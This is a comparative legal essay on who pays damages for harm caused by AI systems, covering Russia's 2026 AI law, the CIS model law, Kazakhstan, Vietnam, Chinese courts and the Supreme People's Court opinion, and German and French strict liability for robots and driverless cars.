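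By 22 June, a shorter, rewritten version of the ministry's text left responsibility for the results of neural networks to future subordinate acts, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026). The government introduced the bill in the Duma on 25 June, as Vedomosti reported, and the Duma passed it at third reading on 8 July. The law firm Denuo's note *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the removal of the liability provisions to the codification council's criticism.

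The president signed the act, and the official portal published it on Sunday 26 July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). It is Federal Law No. 243-FZ. Thotahewage and Tarasenko note in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (2026) that it has only 13 articles. It mostly concerns support for "sovereign" and "national" models built by Russian companies. The main obligations apply to large general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training. Denuo notes that the act does not cover specialised systems or computer vision. It may well not cover the software that steers a delivery robot either, so even if the act had a liability chapter, that chapter might not have covered the most obvious accidents.

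The act still contains one sentence on liability. sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) reports that those who develop, deploy or use large models will be liable for violating the act or its regulations, but that the authorities have not yet introduced specific penalties. This liability is mainly a matter between companies and the state, but it could help a victim indirectly. From 1 March 2027, developers of sovereign and national models must take security measures, set operating rules and document a model's limitations. A claimant who alleges fault could point to a breach of these duties.

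The first provisions took effect on 1 September 2026 (ПРАЙМ, *В России с 1 сентября вступили в силу положения о регулировании ИИ*, 2026). Subordinate acts have so far dealt with other matters. In August, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, officials and companies discussed whether a model's official status should apply to only one version, with a simplified check for later versions. On 27 November the ministry published a package of drafts for public discussion. According to the trade site Sostav, they cover requirements for models and the procedure for granting sovereign and national status.

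Even if a later regulation addresses liability for harm, it can't do what Article 11 attempted. Under Article 3 of the Civil Code, the Code prevails over a government resolution that contradicts it, so only another federal law could take AI out of Article 1079. Developers who wanted Article 11 removed because it mentioned them at all may have ended up worse off, since the Code is stricter than the bill was.

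### Driverless vehicles and insurance

Article 1079 names vehicles first and does not require them to have a driver. Russian rulemakers have therefore had less to decide about strict liability for highly automated vehicles than about who counts as their possessor and who must insure them.

Government Resolution No. 1415 of November 2018 set up a trial of self-driving vehicles on public roads, at first in Moscow and Tatarstan and with a person in the driver's seat. It made the vehicle's owner responsible for accidents during the trial if no other road user was at fault. Developers of the driving system were not responsible merely as developers, though in practice they often owned the test cars. Read literally, the resolution was more lenient towards owners than the Civil Code is. Under Article 1079 of the Code, a pedestrian injured when two vehicles collide can claim the whole loss from either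 possessor, whichever was at fault, and a government resolution could not remove that right.

Later trials have mostly taken place under Federal Law No. 258-FZ, a 2020 statute on experimental legal regimes that lets the government suspend particular rules for named participants in a defined area and for a limited time. The Transport Ministry has been working on a permanent statute for highly automated vehicles. Such a statute could usefully specify whether the possessor is the registered owner, the company that dispatches the vehicle or the company that maintains its software, because these may be three different firms for a driverless taxi.

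In 2024 the legislature amended the law on experimental regimes, which suspend some rules for their participants. Participants that use AI must now insure their liability for harm to other people's lives, health and property. If harm occurs, the authorities set up a commission to establish how it happened. The insurance is useful mainly because a victim who wins a strict liability claim can recover only what the defendant has, and a start-up testing its first ten robots may have very little. The commission may matter just as much in a claim against a developer, where liability still depends on fault and an injured pedestrian cannot realistically examine the software herself. Both requirements apply only inside the experimental regimes, so a company that deploys AI under ordinary law does not have to buy this insurance.

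## How have other post-Soviet states and Vietnam divided liability for AI?

Russia left compensation for AI accidents to its Civil Code after the ministry's liability rules failed. Legislators in other countries with a Soviet legal inheritance have tried at least three approaches. A model law for the former Soviet republics makes several companies jointly liable regardless of fault. Kazakhstan refers victims to its Civil Code, and Vietnam makes the deployer of a high-risk system pay even if the deployer followed every rule.

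### The CIS model law

The Interparliamentary Assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), an organisation of former Soviet republics, writes model laws for member states to copy. On 18 April 2025 it adopted one on AI technologies. A computing institute of the Belarusian academy of sciences had drafted it, according to UIIP NAS of Belarus' *Model Law "On Artificial Intelligence Technologies" Adopted by the CIS Interparliamentary Assembly* (2025).

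In *Trends in the Development of Tort Law* (2026), Andrei Bogustov, a civil lawyer at Grodno State University in Belarus, analyses the liability provisions. Under Article 15, someone harmed by high-risk AI does not have to prove fault. The owner, developer and operator (roughly the deployer) are jointly and severally liable, and joint liability also applies when several AI technologies interact to cause the harm. Article 36 provides for compulsory liability insurance for high-risk activities.

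If a delivery robot with faulty software counted as high-risk, a pedestrian it injured could therefore claim her whole loss from either the delivery firm or the developer. In Russia, her claim against the developer would usually depend on whether the developer was at fault.

Some of the scholars Bogustov discusses think existing law cannot deal with highly autonomous machines, and one of them, Apostolova, wants separate measures directed at the AI itself. Bogustov replies that the model law handles such machines with familiar tools. Strict liability has been spreading since the middle of the twentieth century, as people began to use machines they could not fully control. By extending it to high-risk AI, the model law in effect treats such AI as a source of increased danger, the category in Article 1079 of the Russian code. Compulsory insurance is also familiar, as it has long accompanied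 strict liability.

Bogustov is mostly right about this, but he understates how much Article 15 changes. Article 1079 makes the possessor liable, and a developer that has sold its product normally isn't the possessor. Bogustov also describes Article 15 as "channelling" liability, which usually means directing all claims to one named party so that the others don't have to defend lawsuits or insure against them. Article 15 exposes three parties to the same claim, and all three may have to insure against it.

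Model laws are not binding. The Assembly sent this one to its members' parliaments, which may copy, change or ignore it. Parliaments do sometimes adopt parts of these laws. At the same session, the Assembly adopted a model law on valuing land, as its notice *Heads of CIS Parliaments Adopted Number of Documents at 58th Plenary Session* (2025) records. Kyrgyzstan has already put provisions from that law into its Land Code, according to the Assembly's annual report, *Информация об итогах деятельности Межпарламентской Ассамблеи государств — участников СНГ в 2025 году* (2026).

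The AI law has had less influence on the larger members. Valentina Matvienko, who chairs the Assembly's Council, is also the speaker of the upper house of Russia's parliament, but less than a year later a Russian ministry proposed fault liability with separate shares, the opposite of Article 15 on both points. The speaker of Kazakhstan's Senate also attended the April session, but the AI law Kazakhstan passed that autumn has no provision like Article 15.

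### Kazakhstan: back to the Civil Code

Kazakhstan's AI law, dated 17 November 2025, took effect on 18 January 2026. *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026) calls it the first specialised AI statute in the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union of Russia, Kazakhstan and three other states.

Article 24 of Kazakhstan's law *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) leaves compensation for damage caused by AI systems to the Civil Code. Article 8 makes everyone involved in creating and operating a system responsible according to their role, but it does not explain how to divide a loss between them. The law also classifies systems by risk and by autonomy, but the classification does not affect who pays for an injury. Even the "high autonomy" class, which covers systems whose decisions people cannot correct or cancel, does not trigger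 strict liability.

Khamidullina and Greshnikov, who practise at a Kazakh law firm, expect courts to apply the general rules on wrongs, and think it is "virtually impossible" to prove that a particular programmer or owner was at fault. That seems too pessimistic, because Article 917 of the Kazakh Civil Code presumes fault and the defendant has to disprove it. Article 931, the Kazakh counterpart of Russia's Article 1079, imposes strict liability on those whose activities create increased danger, and lists vehicle owners as an example. The pedestrian hit by a delivery robot may therefore have a good claim without any special rule for AI. A misdiagnosed patient's claim over the software's error is less certain, for the same reasons as in Russia.

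Khamidullina and Greshnikov point out that Kazakhstan's law gives duties to owners, possessors and users but does not define a developer. When a Kazakh company adapts a foreign model for a Kazakh bank, it is hard to tell which duties fall on the foreign supplier.

The second sentence of Article 24 concerns insurance, and press coverage of it was misleading. The bill before the lower house, the Mazhilis (2025), in September provided for insurance "on a voluntary basis". The Senate returned the bill with amendments. Kupbayeva's *Kazakhstan's Parliament passes Artificial Intelligence law* reported that the amendments introduced mandatory liability insurance and that the lower house accepted them. However, the final text only drops the words "on a voluntary basis", so that insurance is to be carried out "in accordance with the laws of the Republic of Kazakhstan".

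This wording does not require anyone to buy insurance, and it specifies no insured party or minimum sum. The Senate removed an obstacle to compulsory insurance, but another law would have to impose it. Amendments that parliament passed in June 2026 did not change Article 24, and that same month Khamidullina and Greshnikov were still advising businesses to insure voluntarily.

### One defendant, with recourse behind it

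Four Kazakh legal scholars have proposed filling the gap by separating "external" liability to the victim from "internal" liability among the companies (Sharivkhan, Satybaldy and colleagues, 2026, *Civil Liability for Damage Caused by Artificial Intelligence Systems*). Suppose a bank's scoring system wrongly refuses someone a loan. At least four parties may have contributed: the model's developer, the data supplier, the integrator that fitted the system into the bank's procedures, and the bank. The customer can't be expected to work out which of them caused the mistake, so she would sue the bank. The bank would then seek recourse from the developer if the model was defective, and from the integrator if the integrator had set it up badly. If the bank had ignored the instructions, it might recover nothing.

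They choose the bank because it selected the system, profits from it and can audit and insure it. They would identify the defendant by function, as the person who introduced the system into professional use and applied its results. They reject "owner" as the test because a small business that rents AI over the internet has little technical control over it. But such a business also introduces the system into professional use and applies its results, so their own test seems to cover it too.

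Sharivkhan and colleagues propose fault-based rather than strict liability. They want courts to treat fault as a failure of organisation, such as launching a system without testing it, and to hold missing logs against the defendant. The customer would know whom to sue, but a bank that had properly tested, documented and supervised its system could still win. Vietnam's legislature, by contrast, decided to make such a defendant liable.

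### Vietnam: the deployer pays even if it complied

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Article 29 starts with the conventional rule that anyone who breaks the law and causes damage must pay compensation under civil law. Under paragraph 2, if a high-risk system causes damage even though it was managed, operated and used in accordance with the regulations, the deployer must still compensate the victim.

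VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full translation on the government's portal, defines a deployer as a party that uses an AI system under its control for professional, commercial or service activities. A clinic is therefore a deployer, but a family with a household robot is not. A system is high-risk if it can cause significant harm to, among other things, life, health or people's legitimate rights and interests.

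Providers classify their own systems, deployers inherit the classification, and the authorities can order a correction. A patient's right to compensation may therefore depend on a classification chosen by a provider with reason to avoid the high-risk category, because high-risk systems must undergo a conformity assessment. The law does not specify whether a court hearing a damages claim may reject the classification.

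Paragraph 2, read literally, protects only the victims of compliant deployers. A clinic that broke the rules would fall under paragraph 1 and ordinary civil law, where it might have more defences. Because that result would be absurd, courts will probably hold a non-compliant deployer to at least the same standard. A smaller uncertainty concerns systems that were already running in March 2026. Their providers and deployers have until March 2027 to meet their compliance obligations, or until September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Paying a victim is not obviously a "compliance obligation", so Article 29 probably applies to these systems already.

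The deployer is exempt from liability in two situations. The first is when the damage resulted entirely from the victim's intentional fault, so a patient who was only careless does not lose her claim on this ground. The second is force majeure or emergency, unless another law provides otherwise. In Vietnamese civil law, "emergency" normally refers to someone who causes a smaller harm to prevent a greater one. Courts may have to decide whether it covers a driverless van that swerves into a parked motorbike to avoid a child, since no person chose to swerve.

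A separate rule covers hacked systems, whether or not they are high-risk. The hacker must pay, and a deployer or provider that was at fault for letting the hacker in is jointly liable. If nobody can find the hacker and the companies' security was adequate, the victim may get nothing, even though the deployer would have had to pay if the same system had failed on its own. This could matter a good deal for software agents, which strangers can sometimes hijack by hiding instructions in a web page.

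The recourse rule is the harshest part of Article 29 for deployers. If a clinic in Hanoi obeys every rule but its diagnostic software misses a tumour because of a flaw in the developer's model, the clinic compensates the patient. According to the Official Gazette translation, published by Việt Nam News as *Law No. 134/2025/QH15 On Artificial Intelligence*, the clinic may ask the developer or provider for reimbursement "if there is an agreement between the parties". If the clinic bought the software on standard terms that do not mention reimbursement, it apparently has no claim under Article 29.

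VGP translates the same words as "subject to any agreement between the parties", which suggests the clinic can claim unless its contract prevents it. The Gazette version is probably the safer guide, since VGP marks its own translation "for reference only". Under either version, a developer with enough bargaining power can leave the loss with the clinic.

The law does little to help the clinic bear that loss. It encourages providers and deployers to buy insurance but doesn't require it. Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a legal point of contact in Vietnam, and a commercial presence or authorised representative there if the system must be certified. This gives a deployer someone in Vietnam to contact, but a point of contact need not have any assets to pay a claim.

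### The draft and the "source of extreme danger"

The government had first proposed terms less favourable to providers. The bill that the science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, presented on 21 November 2025 classed harm by high-risk AI as harm from "sources of extreme danger", according to VietNamNet. Providers and operators could both have been liable without fault. The final law, passed less than three weeks later, dropped the phrase and made providers liable mainly for their own violations, security failures and whatever they had agreed to reimburse.

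The parliamentary committee that reviewed the bill had asked for clearer responsibilities, especially for foreign companies serving Vietnam from abroad. It also wanted the law to distinguish intentional violations and negligence from unforeseeable technical limitations. The final text is clearer about who pays the victim. It is also generous to foreign providers, though it is uncertain whether the committee wanted that.

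The "source of extreme danger" comes from Article 601 of Vietnam's 2015 Civil Code and is recognisably the Soviet category. Unlike Russia's Article 1079, Article 601 does not let judges add new dangers, because anything outside its list needs a basis in law. That explains why the drafters of the AI law thought they had to mention the category. Article 601 makes the owner or authorised possessor liable without fault. It has the same two exemptions as Article 29, and the same rule that a wrongdoer who takes control is liable, jointly with an owner whose fault allowed it. The legislature removed the category's name from the AI law and kept almost everything else, but made the deployer liable.

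### Soviet origin or European influence?

European influence is easiest to see in how these laws classify AI. Vietnam's risk levels, conformity assessments, and provider and deployer roles closely resemble those in the EU's AI Act, and Sharivkhan and colleagues see a similar resemblance in Kazakhstan's risk levels and prohibited practices. Before the CIS model law was ready, Tereschenko and Tokolov (2025), in *Model Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and other Advanced Technologies*, recommended the AI Act as a guide for its drafters and listed liability among the problems common to the CIS countries.

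The AI Act could not have solved that problem, because it has no rules on compensating victims. The European Commission's separate proposal on AI liability would have still required fault but made it easier to prove, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Strict liability in these texts therefore probably comes more from the older civil codes than from EU law. The evidence for this is strong in Vietnam, where Article 29 closely follows Article 601.

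The evidence for a Soviet origin is weaker for the CIS model law, where Bogustov infers the connection because neither rule requires fault. The drafters could have taken the idea from the European Parliament, which in October 2020 had proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, a combination very similar to Articles 15 and 36. Bogustov does not treat liability without fault as peculiarly Soviet, and he supports his account with a study of Western business law and a French treatise on obligations.

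The laws' common origin also explains little about which company is liable. The Soviet rule held the possessor liable, but it does not establish whether that means the developer or the deployer when each controls part of an AI system. The CIS drafters made both liable, while Vietnam's legislature made the deployer liable within weeks of considering a bill that would have covered providers too.

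## Why has China made fault the general rule?

China's Civil Code, like Vietnam's, contains a version of the Soviet "source of increased danger" rule. Yet in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court told judges to require fault in AI cases unless a statute provides otherwise, as statutes do for defective products and, to some extent, for cars. A pedestrian hit by a machine therefore often has a better claim than someone misled by a chatbot.

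### The default and its exceptions

Under Article 1165 of the Code, people who harm the rights or interests of others through their own fault are liable. The article presumes fault only where a statute requires it. Article 1166 likewise imposes liability without fault only where a statute provides for it, so a claimant seeking strict liability must find another provision that imposes it for her kind of harm.

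For most AI accidents, the second provision would be Article 1202, which makes a producer liable for harm caused by a defect in its product. Article 1203 lets the victim claim from the seller instead. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Unlike the Russian rules on defective goods, these articles do not require a consumer purchase, so a pedestrian hit by a delivery firm's robot can sue the manufacturer.

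The Product Quality Law gives producers defences, including that the defect did not exist when the product went into circulation and that the science of the time could not have revealed it. Both would help a manufacturer whose robot developed dangerous behaviour after the sale. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (2024), an article on updating product liability for AI, proposes limiting the second defence according to the system's risk and requiring producers to monitor their products after sale.

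### Why AI is not a "highly dangerous activity"

The Code also has a chapter on highly dangerous activities. Article 1236 makes anyone who causes harm through such an activity liable, and the articles after it cover nuclear facilities, aircraft, explosives, poisons, high voltage, work at height and high-speed rail. The chapter descends from Article 123 of the 1986 General Principles of Civil Law, which had a list very like the Soviet one and included "high-speed means of transport". In 2009, before driverless machines were common, the legislature narrowed that item to rail vehicles and left cars, the closest precedent for such machines, to the traffic statute.

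Article 1236 is broad enough for a bold judge to apply to AI. But Chinese scholars disagree about whether it can support a claim on its own, and courts have rarely gone beyond the listed activities. The Supreme People's Court could not settle the matter by adding AI to the list in a mere opinion. According to People's Court Daily's account of the drafting, *技术不是"免责牌"* (2026), the drafters thought the Civil Code itself required different standards of liability for different uses of AI.

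AI also fits poorly into a category defined by particular activities. A delivery drone probably counts as a civil aircraft, in which case its operator is strictly liable under Article 1238 whether a person or a program flies it. A chatbot that recommends restaurants, by contrast, endangers nobody. The Hangzhou Internet Court refused to apply strict liability to a chatbot, reasoning that generated text is not usually highly dangerous. That reasoning is convincing for text but does not justify excluding a half-tonne warehouse robot from strict liability.

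### A chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan

The chatbot in the Hangzhou case invented a university campus. It offered the user 100,000 yuan if its answer turned out to be wrong, according to 浙江法治报 (2026), a legal newspaper in Zhejiang province. When he pasted in admissions information from the university's website, the chatbot admitted the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

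He lost, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) dates the ruling to December 2025, while Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, dates it to January 2026.

The promise did not bind the company because, in the court's view, an AI cannot be a company's messenger, agent or representative. The company had not set up the program to announce the company's intentions or agreed to be bound by its output. An online shop that uses a chatbot to approve refunds would have a weaker argument that it was not bound.

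The user also claimed that the false answer had wronged him. The court required fault for this claim because it classed the chatbot as a service, not a product. It reasoned that Chinese regulations treat generative AI as a service, and that a general-purpose chatbot has no single intended use and no practical standard for inspecting its answers. It added that the provider could not foresee or control everything the model wrote, and that strict liability might hold back the industry.

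The regulatory label is the weakest of these reasons, since officials chose it to decide who needs approval, not who pays damages. The 2024 article on product liability argues that a product need not be tangible and that even AI output could count as one. The lack of an inspection standard is a better reason, because a court cannot call something defective without knowing how it should have performed. By the same reasoning, however, a program that calculates insulin doses might well be a product, because it has one purpose and an expert can check whether the dose was right.

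After choosing the fault standard, the court applied three duties of care. The provider had to keep illegal and harmful content out of its answers, warn users clearly that answers might be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods to make answers more accurate. It did not have to guarantee that each answer was true. CTILS reports that the provider had used the common technical measures and warned its users.

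The user also failed to prove that he had suffered any loss or that the false answer had affected his decisions. He would therefore probably have lost under strict liability too, since it also requires harm. A claimant with a real injury would be a much harder test of the court's reasoning on fault, for which the case is famous.

### How administrative duties become the standard of care

The duties in the Hangzhou case closely follow the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which seven Chinese agencies issued in 2023. The measures require providers to improve accuracy, handle complaints, label synthetic content and stop illegal output. They were written for regulators, but a court can also use them as a list of what a careful provider does.

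The Guangzhou Internet Court had already used the list against a provider in February 2024. The provider's website had generated pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman, and the court found the provider careless because it had no complaints channel, did not warn users about infringement and did not label the images. The court awarded the rights holder 10,000 yuan.

This makes liability fairly predictable for companies, because they can read the rules before launching a product. But agencies then largely decide how much care companies owe potential victims, and some of their rules have little to do with preventing injuries. Registering a model with the internet regulator, for example, is little evidence that its medical answers are safe. A company that has followed every rule has a strong defence in China, whereas in Vietnam the deployer of a high-risk system would still have to pay compensation.

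Liu Ruishuang would extend this method to hospitals. In *人工智能对医疗损害责任归责原则影响的探讨* (2025), Liu accepts the existing rules where AI plays a minor part in treatment, but considers them unsuitable once the AI's autonomy changes what causes the harm. Liu wants a statute to set specific compliance duties for those who operate medical AI, along with a standard for a "reasonable AI". A patient could then point to a breach of those duties instead of reconstructing how the software reached its output.

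Some patients harmed by diagnostic software may already be able to claim without proving fault. Article 1223 of the Civil Code allows such claims against the manufacturer or the hospital when a defective medical device harms a patient, and China regulates much diagnostic software as a medical device. The Hangzhou court's distinction between products and services would then matter less than whether a defect caused the software to miss the tumour.

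### The opinion of September 2026

In Article 3 of its opinion, the Supreme People's Court sets fault as the default and says judges should consider how and where the AI was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how much harm it could do. For developers and providers, judges look at the precautions taken and what was technically possible, and for users, at how far they could foresee and control the harm.

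The opinion assigns no weights to the factors it lists, so two judges could apply them to the same accident and disagree. Autonomy, for example, can count for or against a finding of fault. If a delivery robot chooses its own route, the firm using it has less control over each turn and so is less likely to be at fault for a bad one. But the robot's autonomy is also a reason to expect more testing from the developer, and to expect the firm to think harder before sending the robot down a crowded street.

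Under Article 2, judges should also distinguish general-purpose models from specialised ones, and open models from closed ones, because developers' control over them differs. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, said in remarks reported by China Youth Daily in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) that liability should match control and the duty of care. Li was talking about copyright, but the same principle appears in most of the opinion.

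Article 7 adapts a rule made for websites to cover false statements about people. Suppose a model generates a false criminal record for a woman. If she sends the provider a notice with her identity and some initial evidence, and the provider does not promptly stop the output, it is liable for the resulting harm. She can also sue a user who deliberately prompted the model to defame her. In *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*, Lv (2026) reports that Si Yanli of the court's research office defended the rule by arguing that providers cannot foresee what users will type or review every result.

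Generative AI differs too much from an online platform to justify this notice rule, although the drafters thought the two were similar enough. Someone defamed in a forum post can sue the person who wrote it, but when a model generates a false criminal accusation that no user prompted, there is no other author to sue. The victim then bears any harm done before the provider is notified, unless she can show that the provider was careless in some other way.

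The Supreme People's Court's adjudication committee, its highest decision-making body, was aware of the risk. According to People's Court Daily, the committee would not rule out applying Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which makes a provider jointly liable if it knew or should have known of an infringement and did nothing, even if it received no notice. The provision is written for infringements by users, so it is an awkward fit for falsehoods that an AI makes up itself. The newspaper also mentions a case in which a court held a provider liable after its AI made up a criminal offence.

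Open-source developers get more lenient treatment. Judges weigh the licence, the safety measures and how much the developer disclosed. People's Court Daily reported the day after the opinion came out that a developer who gives away code modules and publicly explains their functions and security risks may avoid all liability. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University, interviewed for the television programme *News 1+1* (2026), justified this on the grounds that such developers charge nothing and cannot control what happens to the code afterwards.

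Both reasons are weaker for a company that publishes a model for free and earns money by running the same model for customers. The company controls the version it runs, so the exemption should not cover that service. The case is harder when a stranger downloads the free version and uses it to hurt someone. If the stranger cannot be found, the exemption may leave the victim with nobody to sue.

### Robots and cars

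AI systems with a physical body fall mainly under product liability. In *规则转译* (2026), Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, supports treating them differently from generative AI because they can injure people directly, while generative AI mostly produces information. Sun explains that when judges decide whether an AI product was defective, they consider its purpose, its ability to learn and how much control the user had. These factors are close to those for judging fault. Strict liability therefore helps victims less than it seems to, because the parties can still end up arguing about the manufacturer's care when they dispute whether the design was defective.

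In China, a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot would do best to sue the manufacturer if she can show a defect. To recover from the delivery firm, she would ordinarily need to prove fault, unless the robot legally counts as a motor vehicle. If the robot had no defect and the firm was careful, she recovers from neither. In Russia, by contrast, the firm is strictly liable and the developer is usually liable only if at fault.

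Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law sets separate liability rules for cars. Compulsory insurance pays first. When a car hits a pedestrian, the vehicle's side is liable for the rest of the loss if the pedestrian was not at fault, and pays less if the pedestrian was. A vehicle's side that was not at fault still owes up to 10% of the loss, unless the pedestrian caused the collision on purpose. Between two vehicles, liability for the rest depends on fault.

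The opinion applies these existing rules to automated cars, and adds that victims can sue the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the accident. It leaves open who is liable in the driver's place when a car has no driver. Under local rules Shenzhen adopted in 2022, the owner or manager of a fully driverless car pays, and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if the car was defective.

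The more common case today is a car with driver assistance. In *"临危甩锅"成历史* (2026), National Business Daily describes assistance systems that switch off a second before a crash, leaving the driver formally in charge. A criminal guiding case from February 2026 had already confirmed that a driver using assistance is still the driver. Under the opinion, however, if a defect in the car and the driver's fault together cause the harm, the victim can claim from both the driver and the manufacturer or seller.

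Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026) notes that the opinion refers to Article 1172 of the Civil Code. Under that article, each party pays according to its own responsibility, or equally if the court cannot determine their shares, so they are not jointly and severally liable. If the driver has no money, an injured pedestrian therefore loses the driver's share, whereas Russia's rule on joint harm would let her recover everything from the manufacturer if it was liable at all. China's Code has a similar joint rule in Article 1171, but it applies only where each party's conduct was enough by itself to cause all the harm.

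The opinion will probably do less than National Business Daily suggests to end the practice of blaming the driver when the system switches off just before a crash. Switching off is not automatically a defect, and the victim still has to prove one, though courts can now require manufacturers to hand over driving data. A mandatory national standard for driver assistance, in force from 1 January 2027, should help more. Under the Product Quality Law, a product that breaches a safety standard is defective, so courts will have definite requirements to judge the car against.

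A draft revision of China's traffic law would penalise the manufacturer or importer of a driverless car for traffic offences committed while the automated system was driving. The National People's Congress Standing Committee began considering the draft on 25 August 2026. The penalties would not compensate an injured pedestrian, but a recorded offence by the manufacturer would be useful evidence in the pedestrian's claim.

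### The argument from innovation

The court has said that heavy liability could discourage innovation while the industry is still young, according to Zhao in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. The opinion promises an environment that "tolerates failure". In March 2026 the court's president, Zhang Jun, had told the national legislature that judges were leaving a "margin for error" in technological innovation (Dang, 2026, *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*).

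The adjudication committee was stricter than these phrases suggest. Its members wanted to restrain AI companies' drive for profit and insisted that firms that take the gains must also bear responsibility. The fault rule is a compromise, but it lets careful companies leave some of the cost of their errors with the people they injure.

Some of that cost may be worth accepting for a technology that also prevents accidents or treats illness. The industry's youth is a weaker justification. People's Court Daily put the size of China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, and an industry that large should be able to buy insurance. *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (程, 2026), a newspaper commentary, makes a better version of the argument, that uniform strict liability would crush open-source communities and small developers before it troubled the large firms. But a legislator could exempt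 them and still make the operator of a robot fleet strictly liable.

### What Chinese scholars would do instead

*Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* (Wu, 2026) is the best-developed defence of fault. Wu accepts that victims often cannot prove what went wrong, and would address this by requiring transparency and the disclosure of evidence. Wu is also stricter with providers than the court's opinion might suggest, arguing that they should not automatically escape liability by relying on the notice rule or blaming the victim, even when a user's conduct directly caused the harm. Wu would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source systems, despite their greater risk of misuse.

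*人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* (2024) argues for strict liability for high-risk systems, presumed fault for limited-risk systems and ordinary fault for low-risk ones. Victims would claim first from the provider or the user, depending on whether the AI was a product or a service, rather than from the developer. This is close to what Vietnam later enacted for high-risk systems. The proposal aims to compensate victims fully and spread the technology's risks fairly.

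Disclosure can solve much of the problem if somebody was careless and the proof is in a company's files, but it doesn't help a victim when the files show that everyone took care. Wu's approach leaves that loss with the victim, while the 2024 proposal moves it to the business using or supplying a high-risk system. The proposal seems preferable for physical injuries, because a business can insure against the loss and include the premium in its prices. It is less attractive for a general chatbot, because the business could owe damages for an almost unlimited range of wrong answers.

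Scholars proposed a middle way in two drafts of a national AI law. The Model Law, published by a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in 2023, would have put the riskiest systems on a "negative list" and required permits for them. It would have presumed fault when a listed system caused harm and applied the ordinary rule to all other systems. The draft that Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law and others published in March 2024 set separate duties for developers, providers and users. These duties were heavier for "critical" AI, so a person harmed by a critical system would have had more possible breaches to allege.

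The Model Law also exempted people who gave away code modules and clearly explained their functions and risks. The Supreme People's Court later used very similar wording. The 2024 article on product liability treated a separate open-source defence as unnecessary. The court has adopted the scholars' exemption for developers but not their presumption of fault for the riskiest systems, which it could not have introduced without a statute.

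Such a statute may be coming. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said it was speeding up work on an AI law, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly newsletter, *人工智能月刊* (2026).

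## How do Germany, France and the European Union allocate liability?

German law starts from the same rule as Chinese law, that a defendant is liable only if it was at fault, unless a statute provides otherwise. French courts, by contrast, have made people strictly liable for the things in their keeping, so a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot in Lyon does not usually have to show that anyone was careless. In a comparative study of civil liability for AI, Geistfeld, Karner and colleagues sort European strict liability into single instances, general clauses and liability for things. Germany is an obvious example of single instances and France of liability for things, while Italy has a general clause on dangerous activities that is close to the Russian one.

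From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive on defective products adds common rules to these systems. It covers manufacturers and their supply chains, including software makers. Whether a company that only uses a robot has to pay still depends on national law.

### Germany: strict liability needs a statute

Under section 823 of the German Civil Code, the pedestrian has to prove that the delivery firm injured her intentionally or negligently. The courts have made this easier by holding that anyone who creates a danger must take reasonable precautions against it. The firm therefore has to choose a suitable robot, maintain it and watch how it behaves on the street. If the firm did all this, she has no claim against it under section 823.

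In Germany, strict liability requires a statute, and judges do not extend such a statute to similar dangers. In 1908 a storm tore a Zeppelin airship from its moorings near Stuttgart, injuring a spectator. Railways were already strictly liable for accidents, and an airship was surely no safer than a train, but in 1912 Germany's highest court refused to apply the railway rule. The legislature introduced strict liability for aircraft in 1922. A German judge therefore can't extend strict liability to a warehouse robot, even if it proves very dangerous, whereas Article 1079 allows a Russian judge to do so.

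Changing a liability rule can take years. E-scooters have been legal on German roads since 2019, but the strict liability rule for motor vehicles exempted them because they are slow. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, scheduled a vote for 9 July 2026 on making their keepers liable, according to Hausding's *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern* (2026).

### The keeper of a driverless car

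Germany has long had such a statute for cars. Section 7 of the Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's keeper strictly liable for deaths, injuries and property damage arising from its operation. The keeper is whoever uses the vehicle on their own account and decides what happens to it, typically the owner or a long-term lessee. Force majeure is a defence, but as in Russia, it does not include software errors. A pedestrian's carelessness can reduce the award. The driver is also liable unless they disprove fault.

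Sovilj and Zlatanović (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Limits of Traditional Liability*, argue that liability models built around the driver fit highly automated driving badly. That is true of the driver's own liability, but a pedestrian injured in Germany does not depend on it, because the vehicle's keeper is liable whether a person or a program was steering.

Germany has nevertheless amended the Act twice. Since 2017, drivers may take their attention off the road while an automated system is driving, as long as they stay alert enough to take over when the system prompts them or circumstances plainly require it. Whoever switches the system on is still legally the driver. After a crash, the driver may be able to disprove fault by showing that the car gave no warning, which leaves the keeper to pay.

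Since 2021, cars may also drive with nobody at the wheel in operating areas that the authorities have approved. The keeper must arrange for a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes, such as crossing a solid line to get round a broken-down van. The supervisor is not a driver, so the presumption of fault does not apply, and a victim who sues the supervisor must prove negligence. This should seldom matter, because the keeper is strictly liable and the keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the supervisor.

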